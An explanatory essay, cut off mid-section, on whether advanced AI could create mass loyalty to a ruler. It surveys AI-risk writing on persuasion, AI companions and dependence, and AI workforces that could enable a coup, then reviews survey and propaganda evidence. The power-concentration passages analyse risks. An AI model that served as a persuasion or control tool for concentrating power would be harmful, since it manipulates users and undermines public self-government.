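# Could advanced AI enable mass loyalty to a single leader or system?

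## What the claim says and what would have to be true

Mass political loyalty means that most of a population willingly supports one ruler or system of rule, and would continue to do so without pressure. Since about 2020, some researchers and at least one head of an AI company have asked whether advanced AI could produce such loyalty. An AI system might do so by persuading people individually, keeping them company, monitoring them, or making them comfortable enough not to care who governs.

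The claim covers three outcomes that call for different evidence. The most familiar is devotion to a leader. People come to believe that a president or party chief is exceptional through AI that writes speeches, tutors children and answers questions. The second is attachment to an AI system. People trust or love the system itself and may give no thought to politics, but their attachment gives the company or government that runs it power over them, because the operator can change what the system tells them. The third is a contented surrender of liberty. People let their political rights lapse, without necessarily admiring anyone, because life is pleasant and someone else makes the decisions.

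People can easily mistake evidence of one of these outcomes for evidence of another. A survey showing that many people are fond of a chatbot is only weak evidence that they would vote as its owner wished, and no evidence that they would give up voting.

### Loyalty, compliance and dependence

Loyalty is support that a person would keep up even if nobody watched, threatened or paid them, and even if it required some sacrifice. A football supporter who renews a season ticket after the club drops a division is loyal. Compliance is doing what a ruler wants out of fear, reward or habit, whatever one believes. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates once past it is complying. Dependence is relying on a leader or system so heavily that leaving would be hard, with or without devotion. Someone whose bank, doctor and employer all contact them at one old email address depends on the email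 provider and may well dislike it.

Loyalty, compliance and dependence can each put a person in the same crowd. A government that fills a square has shown at least that people comply. Whether they are loyal depends on what they would do if staying at home carried no penalty. People under pressure often state views in public that they do not hold in private, which political scientists call preference falsification. Dependence is also easy to mistake for loyalty, because people return every day to a service they cannot do without. The difference becomes clear when a safe alternative appears. People who were only complying or dependent can then leave, while loyal supporters put up with some loss before they do.

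The AI systems at issue are mostly language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write, converse and answer questions. An assistant is a chatbot or agent, built on such a model, that people use for information, advice and tasks. Developers turn the raw model into a product through post-training, using examples and scored answers to shape how it argues, what it refuses, which side it favours on a contested question and other behaviour. Most of the worry about political influence starts from the fact that a developer can change the behaviour of every copy at once, while each user sees the result in a private conversation.

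### Older accounts of willing obedience

In the 1540s, long before computers, the young Étienne de La Boétie asked in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude* why a million people obey one man whose only power is the power they give him. He argued that nobody needs to fight a tyrant, because a tyrant has no power once the country stops obeying him. He noticed that tyrants train their people "not only in obedience and servility toward themselves, but also in adoration". But he thought tyrants stay in power because the people who run the government profit from it, not because of guards or the common people's adoration. In his account, a handful of men have the tyrant's ear, some hundreds profit under them, and some thousands profit under those hundreds.

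Alexis de Tocqueville, in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), described a mild form of oppression that he thought the old words "tyranny" and "despotism" fit poorly. In it, a vast protective power looks after people's pleasures, spares them the trouble of thinking and covers society with small rules, until the citizens resemble a flock with the government as shepherd. They still vote, and they console themselves for having a guardian by thinking that they chose him.

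Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) goes much further in depicting comfort as a method of rule. Its state conditions children from before birth and keeps adults happy with sex, amusement and a drug called soma. In 1949, after reading *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, Huxley wrote to George Orwell that rulers would find conditioning and suggestion more efficient than clubs and prisons. The rulers in the two novels differ more in their methods than in their aims. Orwell's Party also wants people's love, and it tortures Winston Smith until he feels it.

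The standard term for devotion to a person is charismatic authority, which comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. It rests on followers' belief that a leader has extraordinary gifts, and Weber distinguished it from authority based on tradition or legal rules. He thought it unstable because the leader has to keep proving the gift, and followers drift away when the victories and benefits stop. After the leader's death, the authority either lapses or settles into something more ordinary, such as an office or a dynasty.

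### How AI came into the argument

Several writers have since applied these themes to future technology. Of those considered here, only Dario Amodei explicitly says that AI could make most of a population loyal to a ruler who represses it. The others make narrower claims or base their arguments on force rather than loyalty.

The usual starting point is "The totalitarian threat", the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), though it mentions AI only in a footnote. Caplan argued that the Soviet, Nazi and Maoist regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. The rest was an attempt to remake human nature and turn ordinary, self-interested people into "willing servants of their rulers". The attempt usually alienated the population, but this did not bring the regimes down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin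 and Mao were starving millions. On Caplan's reading, it ended through succession. Senior officials could see that people abroad were richer and happier, they lost faith, and new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

If that is right, the danger to a totalitarian regime comes from secret sceptics inside the party, and the regime can largely do without public devotion. Caplan therefore doubted that better surveillance of the public would make such rule last longer. He allowed that drugs or genetic engineering might one day create a docile population that wanted to do what its government asked, and that the regime would then need much less violence. He also conceded that the sample is tiny, with the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc counting as about one observation. His 5% estimate, which later writers repeat, is the probability that a world totalitarian government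 emerges within a thousand years and lasts a thousand or more, not the probability of mass loyalty.

*Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) moved the discussion to AI itself, soon after the language model GPT-3 had made convincing chatbots look feasible. It considered tools ranging from recommendation feeds to "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say next. Daniel Kokotajlo expected movements to use these tools both to persuade outsiders and to fortify their own members against rival views. A community could, for example, mine its own chat logs to strengthen loyalty within the group. He thought the likely result was fewer and more powerful ideologies, each harder to dislodge. People would then be loyal to an ideology rather than to a leader or system, and more than one ideology would remain. He expected gradual progress, with defences improving too, and gave a 5% chance that the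 problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI evaluation group METR, worked out the mechanism in more detail in "Risks from AI persuasion" (2021). She wrote that the evidence that existing persuasion techniques work is mixed, and that evolution should have left people hard to manipulate in short exchanges with parties they do not trust. But friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than strangers do, and until now nobody could supply that kind of contact at scale. She described an AI companion that a person would have an even chance of bonding with emotionally after some months. It would influence their opinions as a fairly charismatic partner would, except that somebody else would choose the opinions.

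In her other scenario, an AI assistant gives correct and useful answers on everyday matters, where the user can check them. Because of that record, the user starts to trust it more than human friends on questions they can't check. The user then lets it summarise the news and ends up locked in to that one product. The user becomes dependent on the assistant without needing to feel any affection for it, and the operator can then influence their political views if it wants to. Barnes meant both scenarios as benchmarks for moderately competent persuasion, and had no experiment showing that anyone had met them. Her central forecast for the following ten years was that AI tutors would indoctrinate children little better than existing schools do, but that authoritarian states would control their populations considerably more effectively, partly by filtering information and nudging opinion on minor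 issues.

Stephen Clare's 2024 article on stable totalitarianism for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, hardly relies on loyalty. Clare defines totalitarianism by the "complete, enforced subservience" of the population, and says these regimes use mass violence and intrusive policing because most people do not welcome it. In his account, AI could help a dictator defeat foreign rivals and find and crush resistance at home, and could carry on his programme after his death. Using a calculation he calls highly simplified, Clare estimates the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1% over roughly the next century.

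In writing on extreme power concentration, "loyalty" can mean the loyalty of machines rather than of people, so it helps to check which is meant. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the research organisation Forethought, uses the word mainly for machines in *Extreme power concentration* (first published in 2025). Hadshar points out that large undertakings now need many human workers, who must be convinced that the project is at least acceptable. An AI workforce removes that need. Military systems that obey one official personally could even make a coup possible with very few human accomplices.

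Hadshar thinks power-seekers mainly need the public to be confused. Biased AI advisers and persuasion campaigns could leave people unable to see what is happening or to organise against it, though she doubts this would be enough on its own. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she also sketched a scenario close to Tocqueville's flock, in which elections continue, nobody has a job, and the candidate with the most generous handouts wins. People go along with it because they are getting rich, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

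The boldest and most recent claim comes from *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) by Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The essay lists propaganda separately from autonomous weapons and surveillance among the ways AI could entrench autocracy. Amodei predicts that much more powerful models, present in people's daily lives and able to influence them over months or years, could probably brainwash "many (most?)" people into any ideology. A leader could use them to secure loyalty even under repression that would drive most populations to revolt. He also worries that AI companies could brainwash their users, although they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

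Amodei cites "AI girlfriends" and "AI psychosis" as evidence. The second is the popular label for cases in which people develop or deepen delusions during long chatbot conversations. These examples show that a model can strongly influence some users, but not that an operator can move most of a population towards a belief the operator chose, which the prediction requires. The prediction is a forecast about systems far more capable than those of early 2026.

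### Five links that must all hold

For AI to make most of a population loyal to a single leader or system, five conditions must hold: the messages must reach people, the messages must persuade them, the change must last, rival voices must be weak, and the support must survive bad times. All five together are less likely than any one alone. If each had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice the conditions are not independent, since a ruler who controls the country's only AI assistant is much closer to both reaching people and silencing rivals. The calculation shows why each condition should be examined, but it is not a forecast.

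User counts alone don't measure an AI assistant's political reach. Amodei notes that some AI companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, but a person who uses an assistant only for recipes and spreadsheets has not yet heard anything from it about the government. People who raise politics with a chatbot may also differ from those who never would.

A ruler with the genuine support of 35% of adults needs to gain more than 15 percentage points (pp) to reach a majority. The new supporters must be willing to act even when it requires some sacrifice; a changed answer on a questionnaire is only a beginning. Their support must also last after the conversation with the AI ends. A ruler could try to avoid this requirement by keeping the conversation going indefinitely, as in Barnes's companion scenario, but then nobody could tell whether the support would last without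 the AI.

Rival voices include other AI assistants, relatives, foreign news and what people see for themselves when they shop. The competing ideologies Kokotajlo describes would all use persuasion tools, and some of their efforts would cancel out. The officials Caplan describes lost faith because they could compare their country with its neighbours. Experiments in which participants hear only one side, from one source, don't test whether persuasion holds up against rival voices, however large the effect they find.

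Bad times are the hardest test of loyalty, and almost the only test for people who have contentedly given up their liberty. Hadshar's voters accept that loss while they are getting richer, and Weber's followers stay while the leader delivers results. A lost war or a cut in handouts would show whether they had any other reason to be loyal. An observer would have to find out whether people kept supporting the ruler when they could safely have stopped. The regime's survival alone would not show this, because Stalin and Mao kept power through famines without needing anyone's affection.

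## How to tell loyalty from fear

Even a ruler can't easily tell loyal supporters from people who are only complying. Wintrobe (2012) points out in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator can't use force or money to find out whether the population genuinely worships him. Anyone who claims that AI has made a population devoted therefore has to show that the devotion is real.

### Why unanimous support can vanish

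The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised nearly everyone, including the revolutionaries. In his model, people choosing which side to take in public weigh reputation against integrity. Reputation covers the rewards and punishments for taking a side, which can grow as that side gains supporters. Integrity is the satisfaction of saying what one believes. People ignore the effect of their choice on the country, because one person's stance hardly changes what happens to it.

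Let *x* run from 0, for someone who privately wants what the government wants, to 1, for someone who privately wants what the opposition wants. Let *S* be the share of people whom that person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person supports the government in public as long as

f(1 − S) + N(1 − x) > F(S) + N(x)

Here f and F are the reputational rewards for siding with the government and the opposition, and N is the satisfaction of staying close to one's own view. As S rises, the left side shrinks and the right side grows, until the person switches. People who dislike the government more switch sooner. In his work on riots, Granovetter (1978) had already called this switching point a threshold, meaning the proportion of the group a person must see join before joining too.

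Suppose ten neighbours each have a threshold, the number of others who must already be protesting before they will join: 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The neighbour with a threshold of 0 protests first. Nobody has a threshold of 1, so nobody joins, and the other nine look loyal. Then a policeman insults one of the two neighbours with a threshold of 2, and that person's threshold drops to 1. The next time the first neighbour protests, the insulted neighbour joins. Two protesters are enough to bring out the other neighbour with a threshold of 2, three are enough for the next, and so on until all ten are protesting.

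Nine of the ten have the same thresholds as before. A door-to-door poll the previous week might have recorded 90% support for the government. The crowd of ten is also misleading, because the last to join may privately prefer the old government and have come out only because staying at home had become dangerous.

In one of Kuran's worked examples, a fifth of the population (weighted by influence) privately wants everything the opposition wants, but nobody admits it. If people came to believe that more than 15% of the population opposed the government, everyone would end up changing sides. In another example, nobody publicly opposes the government either, but no rumour could start a revolt because too few people privately want one. An observer who sees only public behaviour can't tell the two cases apart.

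Iran is his main historical example. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left, a CIA study described his position as very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that the Shah could be toppled. As late as December 1978, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April 1979.

Kuran acknowledges that the theory explains a collapse afterwards much better than it predicts one, because nobody can see a revolt coming if people hide their views well. Unanimous support therefore proves neither loyalty nor hidden hatred. To tell them apart, researchers need a way to ask people what they think without exposing them.

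### How a list experiment works

A list experiment is a survey method that estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual revealing it. Suppose researchers want to know how many people support a president. They split 1,000 respondents at random into two groups of 500. People in the control group see three harmless statements, such as ones about drinking tea, enjoying football and owning a bicycle, and say how many are true of them, but not which. People in the treatment group see the same three statements plus a fourth, "I support the president", and also say only how many are true.

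Suppose the control group's answers average 1.40 and the treatment group's average 2.02. Random assignment means that, apart from chance, the two groups respond alike to the statements about tea, football and bicycles, so the extra 0.62 must come from the fourth statement. That means about 62% of people support the president. If 80% say they do when an interviewer asks directly, the gap of 18 percentage points is a first estimate of preference falsification.

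This method is less precise than a direct question. Differences over tea and bicycles add noise to the answers, and with typical variation the 62% in this example would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, compared with about 2.5 points for a direct question to the same 1,000 people. The protection can also fail, because answering "four" reveals that a person supports the president and answering "none" reveals that they don't. The method also can't reach people who refuse to be interviewed.

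### Putin's popularity

In January 2015, 86% of Russians surveyed said they supported Vladimir Putin when asked directly. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) checked this figure with list experiments, in which people say how many politicians on a list they support but not which ones. The samples were nationally representative, with about 1,600 Russians in each. In one experiment, the control group saw a list of three well-known party leaders, and the treatment group saw the same list plus Putin. The control group supported 1.11 politicians on average and the treatment group 1.92, which implies 81% support for Putin. The difference of 5 percentage points from the direct answers could easily be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that his support was largely genuine.

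They repeated the exercise between November 2020 and June 2021, when the government had become more openly repressive and its best-known opponent, Alexei Navalny, had been poisoned and then jailed. This time, estimates of Putin's support from the lists were 9 to 23 percentage points lower than those from direct answers, and in most rounds they were below half. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023), by Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, explains why they did not conclude from this gap that fear was hiding his unpopularity.

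The researchers had also run placebo lists, with names that Russians have little reason to lie about. These included the Cuban leader Fidel Castro, the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, and Pavel Grudinin, a former Communist presidential candidate whose supporters might, if anything, have hidden their support from an interviewer.

| Figure and date | Direct question | List estimate | Gap (pp) |
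|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, March 2021 (two lists) | 63% | 40% and 44% | 23 and 19 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30% | 18% | 12 |
| Navalny, March 2021 | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

In 2021, measured support for Castro among Russians fell by as much as support for Putin when respondents said only how many names on a list they supported, instead of answering about each man directly. Few Russians would have been afraid to admit that they disliked Castro, so the likelier cause is artificial deflation, in which people tend to undercount, and undercount more when the list is longer. Deflation lowers the estimate for any added name, and the resulting drop in a politician's measured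 support looks the same as one caused by fear.

A rough correction is to subtract the placebo's gap from Putin's, which leaves 7 pp for June 2022. When the researchers used a list of ordinary statements instead of politicians, the gap was 29 pp for Putin and 31 pp for Castro, which leaves −2 pp. Each gap has a margin of error of roughly 9 or 10 pp, so neither remainder differs clearly from zero. The correction also assumes that deflation is the same for every name. The Navalny result is a reason to doubt that, unless his real support was well above what people admitted. Frye and colleagues think it more plausible that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested, but they don't rule out some falsification.

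In *Authoritarian Rallying as Reputational Cascade*, Hale (2022) found that three quarters of those who newly rallied to Putin when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 were dissembling to some degree. He used a list experiment and a survey that followed the same people through the annexation. His result need not conflict with the 81% found in 2015, because most of Putin's supporters were not new.

The Levada Center, the pollster that ran the later list experiments, still recorded 85–87% approval in its monthly surveys in 2024, according to the Russian investigative outlet IStories (2024). Even if all of that approval is sincere, it isn't yet loyalty. Approval measured by the direct question fell from 88% in March 2015 to 63% in November 2020 and was back at 84% by June 2022, so at least a fifth of Russians give or withhold their approval according to events.

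### Support for the Chinese Communist Party

The gap between direct answers and list estimates is wider in China. A team at the University of Southern California ran two online surveys there, in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people chosen to match the census on age, gender, income and province. In June, 94% said outright that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, while the list estimate was 65–70%. The figures were 91% and about 65% for the view that the government worked for the people, and 86% and just over 50% for the view that China's system of government was best for the country. The team treats even the list estimates as upper limits, because some respondents may have feared online surveillance too much to answer a list honestly.

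Of those who said they would not protest against the government, only 8% gave fear of the consequences as the reason. In the list version, nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

The team describes this as nearly three times the falsification found in Russia, but it uses the Russian lists of 2015 for comparison. The gaps in Russia in 2020–22 were often above 20 pp, and the placebo lists suggest that most of that was deflation. The Chinese article reports no placebo list, so deflation could also explain part of its gap, and true support could then be higher than the "upper limit".

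Deflation can't explain the protest result, though, because undercounting would have lowered that figure, and it rose. Careless answering might explain it, because under one standard model of survey error, random answers pull every estimate towards 50%, and all four Chinese figures moved that way. But the team found much the same results after excluding the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents as inattentive, so carelessness is unlikely to be the full explanation.

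Other list experiments in China have found less overstatement. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang) cites one from a face-to-face survey in 2012–13 that found only 4 percentage points more distrust than direct questions did, and its own estimates of how much people overstate their trust in government range from 5 to 14 points. Some of this spread may come from how the interviews were conducted. In person, respondents sometimes count on their fingers, which reveals their views, while *Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2022) found that an online list experiment in Russia exaggerated support for Putin instead of lowering the estimate. A pooled analysis of 21 experiments found that people overstate their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14 points. Some people in China almost certainly hide their views from pollsters, but the share could be anywhere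 from a few per cent to nearly a third. On every estimate, at least half the population supports the government when asked indirectly.

### What a personality cult is for

Belief is hard to separate from fear in surveys, and harder still in the portraits, songs and birthday parades of a personality cult. Scholars disagree about what such a cult does for a ruler, and their explanations imply different effects from AI, which makes praise nearly free to produce. The AI-made songs and videos about Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, are an early example.

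On the most familiar account, people who hear often enough that the leader is wise come to believe it. AI would then matter mainly by making the praise better, with good songs instead of stilted slogans and versions for every taste. If this account is right, private support should rise along with public support, and a list experiment with a placebo should be able to detect a large rise.

Political scientist Haifeng Huang (2015) argues that much propaganda is meant to deter protest by showing the state's strength, not to persuade anyone. His example is *Xinwen Lianbo*, the evening news programme that Chinese state television broadcasts nationwide. Viewers ridicule it, and the broadcaster has kept its stiff style despite many calls for reform. Huang argues that being able to air such a programme every evening shows how strong the state is. He found that Chinese students with more political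 education at university were no more satisfied with the system, but were more likely to think the state was strong and less willing to take part in dissent.

That was only a correlation, so Huang then ran an experiment, reported in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*. In April 2016, he recruited 598 people through a Chinese crowd-working site and randomly assigned them to read nothing or one of three real pieces of propaganda: an adoring poem about Xi Jinping, a savage editorial against a businessman who had criticised the government, or a report that 95% of overseas viewers had enjoyed the state's New Year gala. On scales from 0 to 1, readers of the poem rated the government 0.086 lower than the control group did and were 0.061 more interested in moving abroad. Across all three pieces, readers were 0.069 less willing to protest.

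The readers criticised the government more. If they had simply become more careful about what they told a researcher, they would have praised it instead. The effects are modest, the fall in willingness to protest is only marginally significant for the poem alone, and the sample was younger and better educated than China's population as a whole. Still, the experiment shows that a cult can lower people's opinion of a ruler and deter opposition at the same time.

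If Huang is right, AI could weaken a leader's cult by making praise easy to produce. The gala and the nightly news impress people because few organisations could impose them on a whole country. A million flattering videos wouldn't have that effect if anyone with an AI subscription could make them. A ruler who wanted to look strong would have to do things that AI hasn't made easy, such as filling stadiums, taking over every channel at seven o'clock or keeping mockery off the internet. The irritation that Huang measured might well remain even after the propaganda had stopped deterring dissent.

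In Syria under Hafez al-Assad, participation mattered more than the message. Official praise once called him the country's "premier pharmacist". Lisa Wedeen's *Acting "As If"* (1998) retells a story she heard from a close friend of the soldier involved. A visiting officer ordered soldiers to recount their dreams of the night before. One had seen the leader's image in the sky and climbed ladders of fire to kiss it, and another had seen him crush the sun in his hand. A third, whom Wedeen calls M, said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's bedroom. The army beat and discharged him. M later explained that his mother stood for his country.

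Wedeen concluded from two and a half years of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews that the Syrian government cared little whether people believed in the cult of Assad. It wanted them to act "as if" they did, and each performance was a public act of obedience. Such interviews can show how people experienced the cult, but not what share of Syrians privately admired Assad.

On this account, it matters little who writes the poem as long as a person has to stand up and recite it. AI-generated praise that involved no citizens would add nothing to the ruler's control. An AI system that asked every citizen for a personal tribute each morning and recorded the answers could add a good deal, because it would bring the officer's demand into every home. Public displays of devotion would multiply without any change in private opinion, and anyone who measured loyalty by counting them would wrongly conclude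 that it had surged.

Other scholars look at officials rather than the public. Most people find it unpleasant to praise a leader absurdly, but those who believe the praise or have no scruples mind it less. *Cults of personality, preference falsification, and the dictator's dilemma* (Crabtree, Kern and Siegel, 2020) shows with a formal model that a dictator can use this difference to sort subordinates into suitable jobs. In the model, he needs both people who love him and people who will do unpleasant work. He must also keep demanding more extreme praise, because the old kind becomes normal.

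Xavier Marquez, who also studies leader cults, is less sure that the test works. *Unscrupulous Flattery* (Marquez, 2020) explains that when rewards or punishments are large enough, opportunists flatter as hard as believers and the ruler can't tell them apart. He calls the result "flattery inflation". In the 1930s, for example, Soviet institutions competed to take the names of Stalin's lieutenants until nearly every one bore a leader's name and the honour meant little. Some had practical motives. A medical institute wanted Molotov's name as part of a bid to award doctorates, and a university asked for Kaganovich's partly to get money for a dormitory. Marquez thinks the cult at the top of Soviet politics served mainly to stop Stalin's colleagues from uniting against him.

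AI would speed up the inflation of praise. An official can now produce a fluent essay on the leader's genius in seconds, so length and eloquence no longer show effort. Signing it is still embarrassing, and would still damage the official's reputation if the leader fell. A ruler who understood this would ignore the prose and look for acts that still require sacrifice. China Focus' *Beijing's Game of Thrones* describes one from 2017, when Beijing's party secretary, Cai Qi, committed himself to Xi's plan to move much of the capital's commerce and industry elsewhere, even though it could greatly harm the city he ran.

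These accounts can all be true of one cult. The same parade might move some children, frighten a dissident and give a provincial governor a chance to show support in public. More praise would be expected under every one of these accounts, so an observer who wants to know whether AI has increased loyalty should ask whether private opinion has changed.

### What counts as evidence

The best evidence of loyalty is a sacrifice that nobody ordered or paid for. Kuran mentions supporters of the Shah who held out, at great risk to themselves, even after he was deposed. By then they had nothing to gain from him and much to fear from his enemies. Volunteering for a dangerous post or giving money anonymously is also evidence of loyalty. Enlisting for a large bonus is weaker evidence, because the soldier may mainly want the money.

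The next best evidence of loyalty is what people do when they think nobody is watching. Kuran defines a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot, and an honestly run secret ballot is still one of the best ways to measure it. A list experiment can substitute for a ballot if the researchers include placebo names. Both methods require people to believe that their answers are secret, which is hard to believe for someone who suspects that their phone is being used to monitor them.

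Support that lasts through bad times is also evidence of loyalty, but only if people know what went wrong and hold the ruler responsible. If a government hides its defeats or blames them on foreigners, that loyalty hasn't been tested. After a ruler falls, people who admired him have reason to deny it, so interviews from that period can understate past loyalty as badly as earlier ones overstated it.

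An approval poll in a repressive country is weak evidence of how many people are loyal, but it can still show change. If fear and the interviewing method stay about the same between rounds, a drop of 20 percentage points probably means that real support has fallen. Crowds are informative mainly when attending is risky. Barbera (2019) argues that a mass protest reveals more about people's willingness to act than social media messages do, because protesting demands more of them. By the same reasoning, a rally for the ruler reveals less about loyalty, since the risk lies in staying away.

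Online praise is the weakest evidence of loyalty. It has always taken little effort to post, and now that AI can write them, the number of admiring comments under a leader's video doesn't even show how many people wrote them.

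## What propaganda and indoctrination achieved before AI

Governments and religious movements tried to win devotion long before AI existed, and their results provide a baseline for what AI might do. The effect of propaganda is hard to isolate because people choose what to listen to and propagandists target people who are likely to agree. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to politics determines who hears a message. For example, if villages where a hill blocks the radio signal behave differently from similar villages with a clear signal, the broadcasts probably caused the difference. This method can't detect influence that reached everyone equally, so it may understate what a whole system of propaganda achieved.

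### Radio and the Nazi vote

German radio was used against the Nazis until early 1933 and for them afterwards, so researchers can compare its effects in the two periods. *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compared areas with better and worse reception, and used local subscription figures to check that better reception meant more listeners. In the last years of the Weimar Republic, the democratic government broadcast political news that favoured its own side, and support for the Nazis grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the stations began to broadcast for him, and by the election of 5 March radio was helping the Nazis.

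That took only five weeks, but the election also shows the limits of what the Nazis could achieve. Their share of the vote rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9%. Radio was only one possible reason, because the police were also arresting opponents and Nazi stormtroopers were attacking them. Even with these advantages, the Nazis did not win a majority in the last election that other parties could contest.

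Radio then helped the party recruit members. By that time membership could help a person's career, so new members weren't necessarily loyal. The broadcasts also led more people to denounce Jews to the authorities and write anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Radio was most effective where anti-Semitism had historically been strong. Where it had been weak, Adena and colleagues found a backlash, with fewer such acts in places that received the broadcasts.

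### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized control of Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Throughout the killing, the popular radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi. To estimate how much the station added to the violence, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, calculated how much of each of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. He then compared villages within the same district that differed mainly in whether a hill blocked the signal. He measured participation by counting the people whom local courts later prosecuted. The courts prosecuted about 77,000 cases of organised violence, mostly by militias, and 432,000 cases of violence by individuals.

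A village with full coverage had 62–69% more prosecutions than one with none. Few villages came close to full coverage, though, and a typical difference in reception (one standard deviation) raised participation by 12–13%. Nationwide, Yanagizawa-Drott attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. He found no significant effect when he ran the same analysis on the state station, Radio Rwanda, whose broadcasts were much less extreme, so access to a radio was not enough to increase the killing. RTLM also appeared to have more effect where few people could read and where Tutsis were a small minority.

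Much of RTLM's effect on militias came through other people. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that the station added about 6,000 militia members through radio reception in their own villages and 16,000 through reception in nearby villages. He found no such spillover between villages for individual violence. This fits interviews in which perpetrators said the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

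The 10% is a share of the perpetrators, not the share of listeners whom RTLM converted, and many of these perpetrators may have taken part without changing their minds. RTLM told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that anyone who refused was an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was real, since soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Other people wanted loot, and killers later described the cattle and sheet metal they had carried home. In these cases radio increased compliance, and the numbers don't measure loyalty to the new government.

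Later researchers have disputed whether the effect was as large as 10%, or whether it can be measured at all. Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that reception in a village doesn't reliably show who was listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and at neighbours' houses, and may have carried radios up to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member spent his mornings listening on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. In the 1991 census, 34% of households owned a radio, but by Yanagizawa-Drott's measure the signal reached only about 20% of the population.

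Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, also tested whether knowing a village's radio reception helps to predict its violence. Given two villages, Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model identified the one with more participants 64.4% of the time with the information about radio and 64.5% of the time without it. This is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems, because a difference of 12% would hardly help to rank villages that also differed in many other ways, and random errors in measuring who listened would normally make a real effect look smaller. But Danning suggests that one error might not be random, because the shape of the land could have influenced both the predicted signal and where people built their houses.

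The more serious challenge comes from *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024), which used more accurate measures of both radio coverage and participation. It found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part in the violence. However, violence was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, and the paper suggests that radio helped to assemble the first group of killers there.

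The political scientist Scott Straus reached a similar view with less information about where RTLM could be heard. *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* compared four guesses at the station's range with the dates on which killing began, and none matched them well. Straus accepted that RTLM had set off particular attacks, especially around the capital, by naming people and places. The international court that convicted the station's founders listed about ten such cases. Straus concluded that the station's effect was "marginal but real". He also interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that people in their own communities had mobilised most of them. In one district the killing started nearly two weeks late, the day after the country's new president visited.

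RTLM therefore probably helped those ready to kill find their victims and start sooner. Estimates of how many others it led to take part range from no detectable number to a tenth of all perpetrators.

### What schools achieved

The strongest evidence that a state can change people's beliefs for life comes from German schools under the Nazis. The German Social Survey asked people about their attitudes to Jews in 1996 and 2006, more than fifty years after the regime fell. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) compared the answers by birth year. People who had grown up under the Nazis were much more anti-Semitic than those born before or after. They were also two to three times as likely as the population as a whole to be committed anti-Semites, meaning people who gave extreme answers to a range of questions.

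People who had been children under the Nazi regime were more anti-Semitic than those who were already adults in 1933. Neither old age nor living under the regime can explain this, because the second group was older and had lived under it too. Voigtländer and Voth judged that schooling had probably been more effective than radio or cinema. The increase in anti-Semitism was greatest among people from districts that had supported anti-Semitic parties before 1914, where teachers could build on what children were already hearing at home.

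Sokol (2015) reported in the *Jerusalem Post* that 17% of German respondents of all ages said Jews were to blame for their fate, and 25% felt uncomfortable about a relative marrying a Jew. The figures are not specific to the generation that went to school under Hitler. Committed anti-Semites were a minority even in that generation.

The survey also measured hatred of a minority, not loyalty to a leader. Someone could keep the prejudice for sixty years without wanting the dictatorship back. Nazi schools taught both devotion to Hitler and contempt for Jews, and these results show only that the contempt often lasted. Defeat gave Germans many reasons to change their minds about Hitler, but they seldom met Jews and had much less reason to give up the prejudice.

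A Chinese textbook reform offers a cleaner comparison because the content changed while the schools stayed the same. Between 2004 and 2010, China's provinces introduced a new high-school politics curriculum in different years. In each province, one year's intake studied the old textbooks and the next year's studied the new ones. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University and compared these neighbouring year groups. They could separate the curriculum's effect from ordinary differences between older and younger students because the provinces switched at different times.

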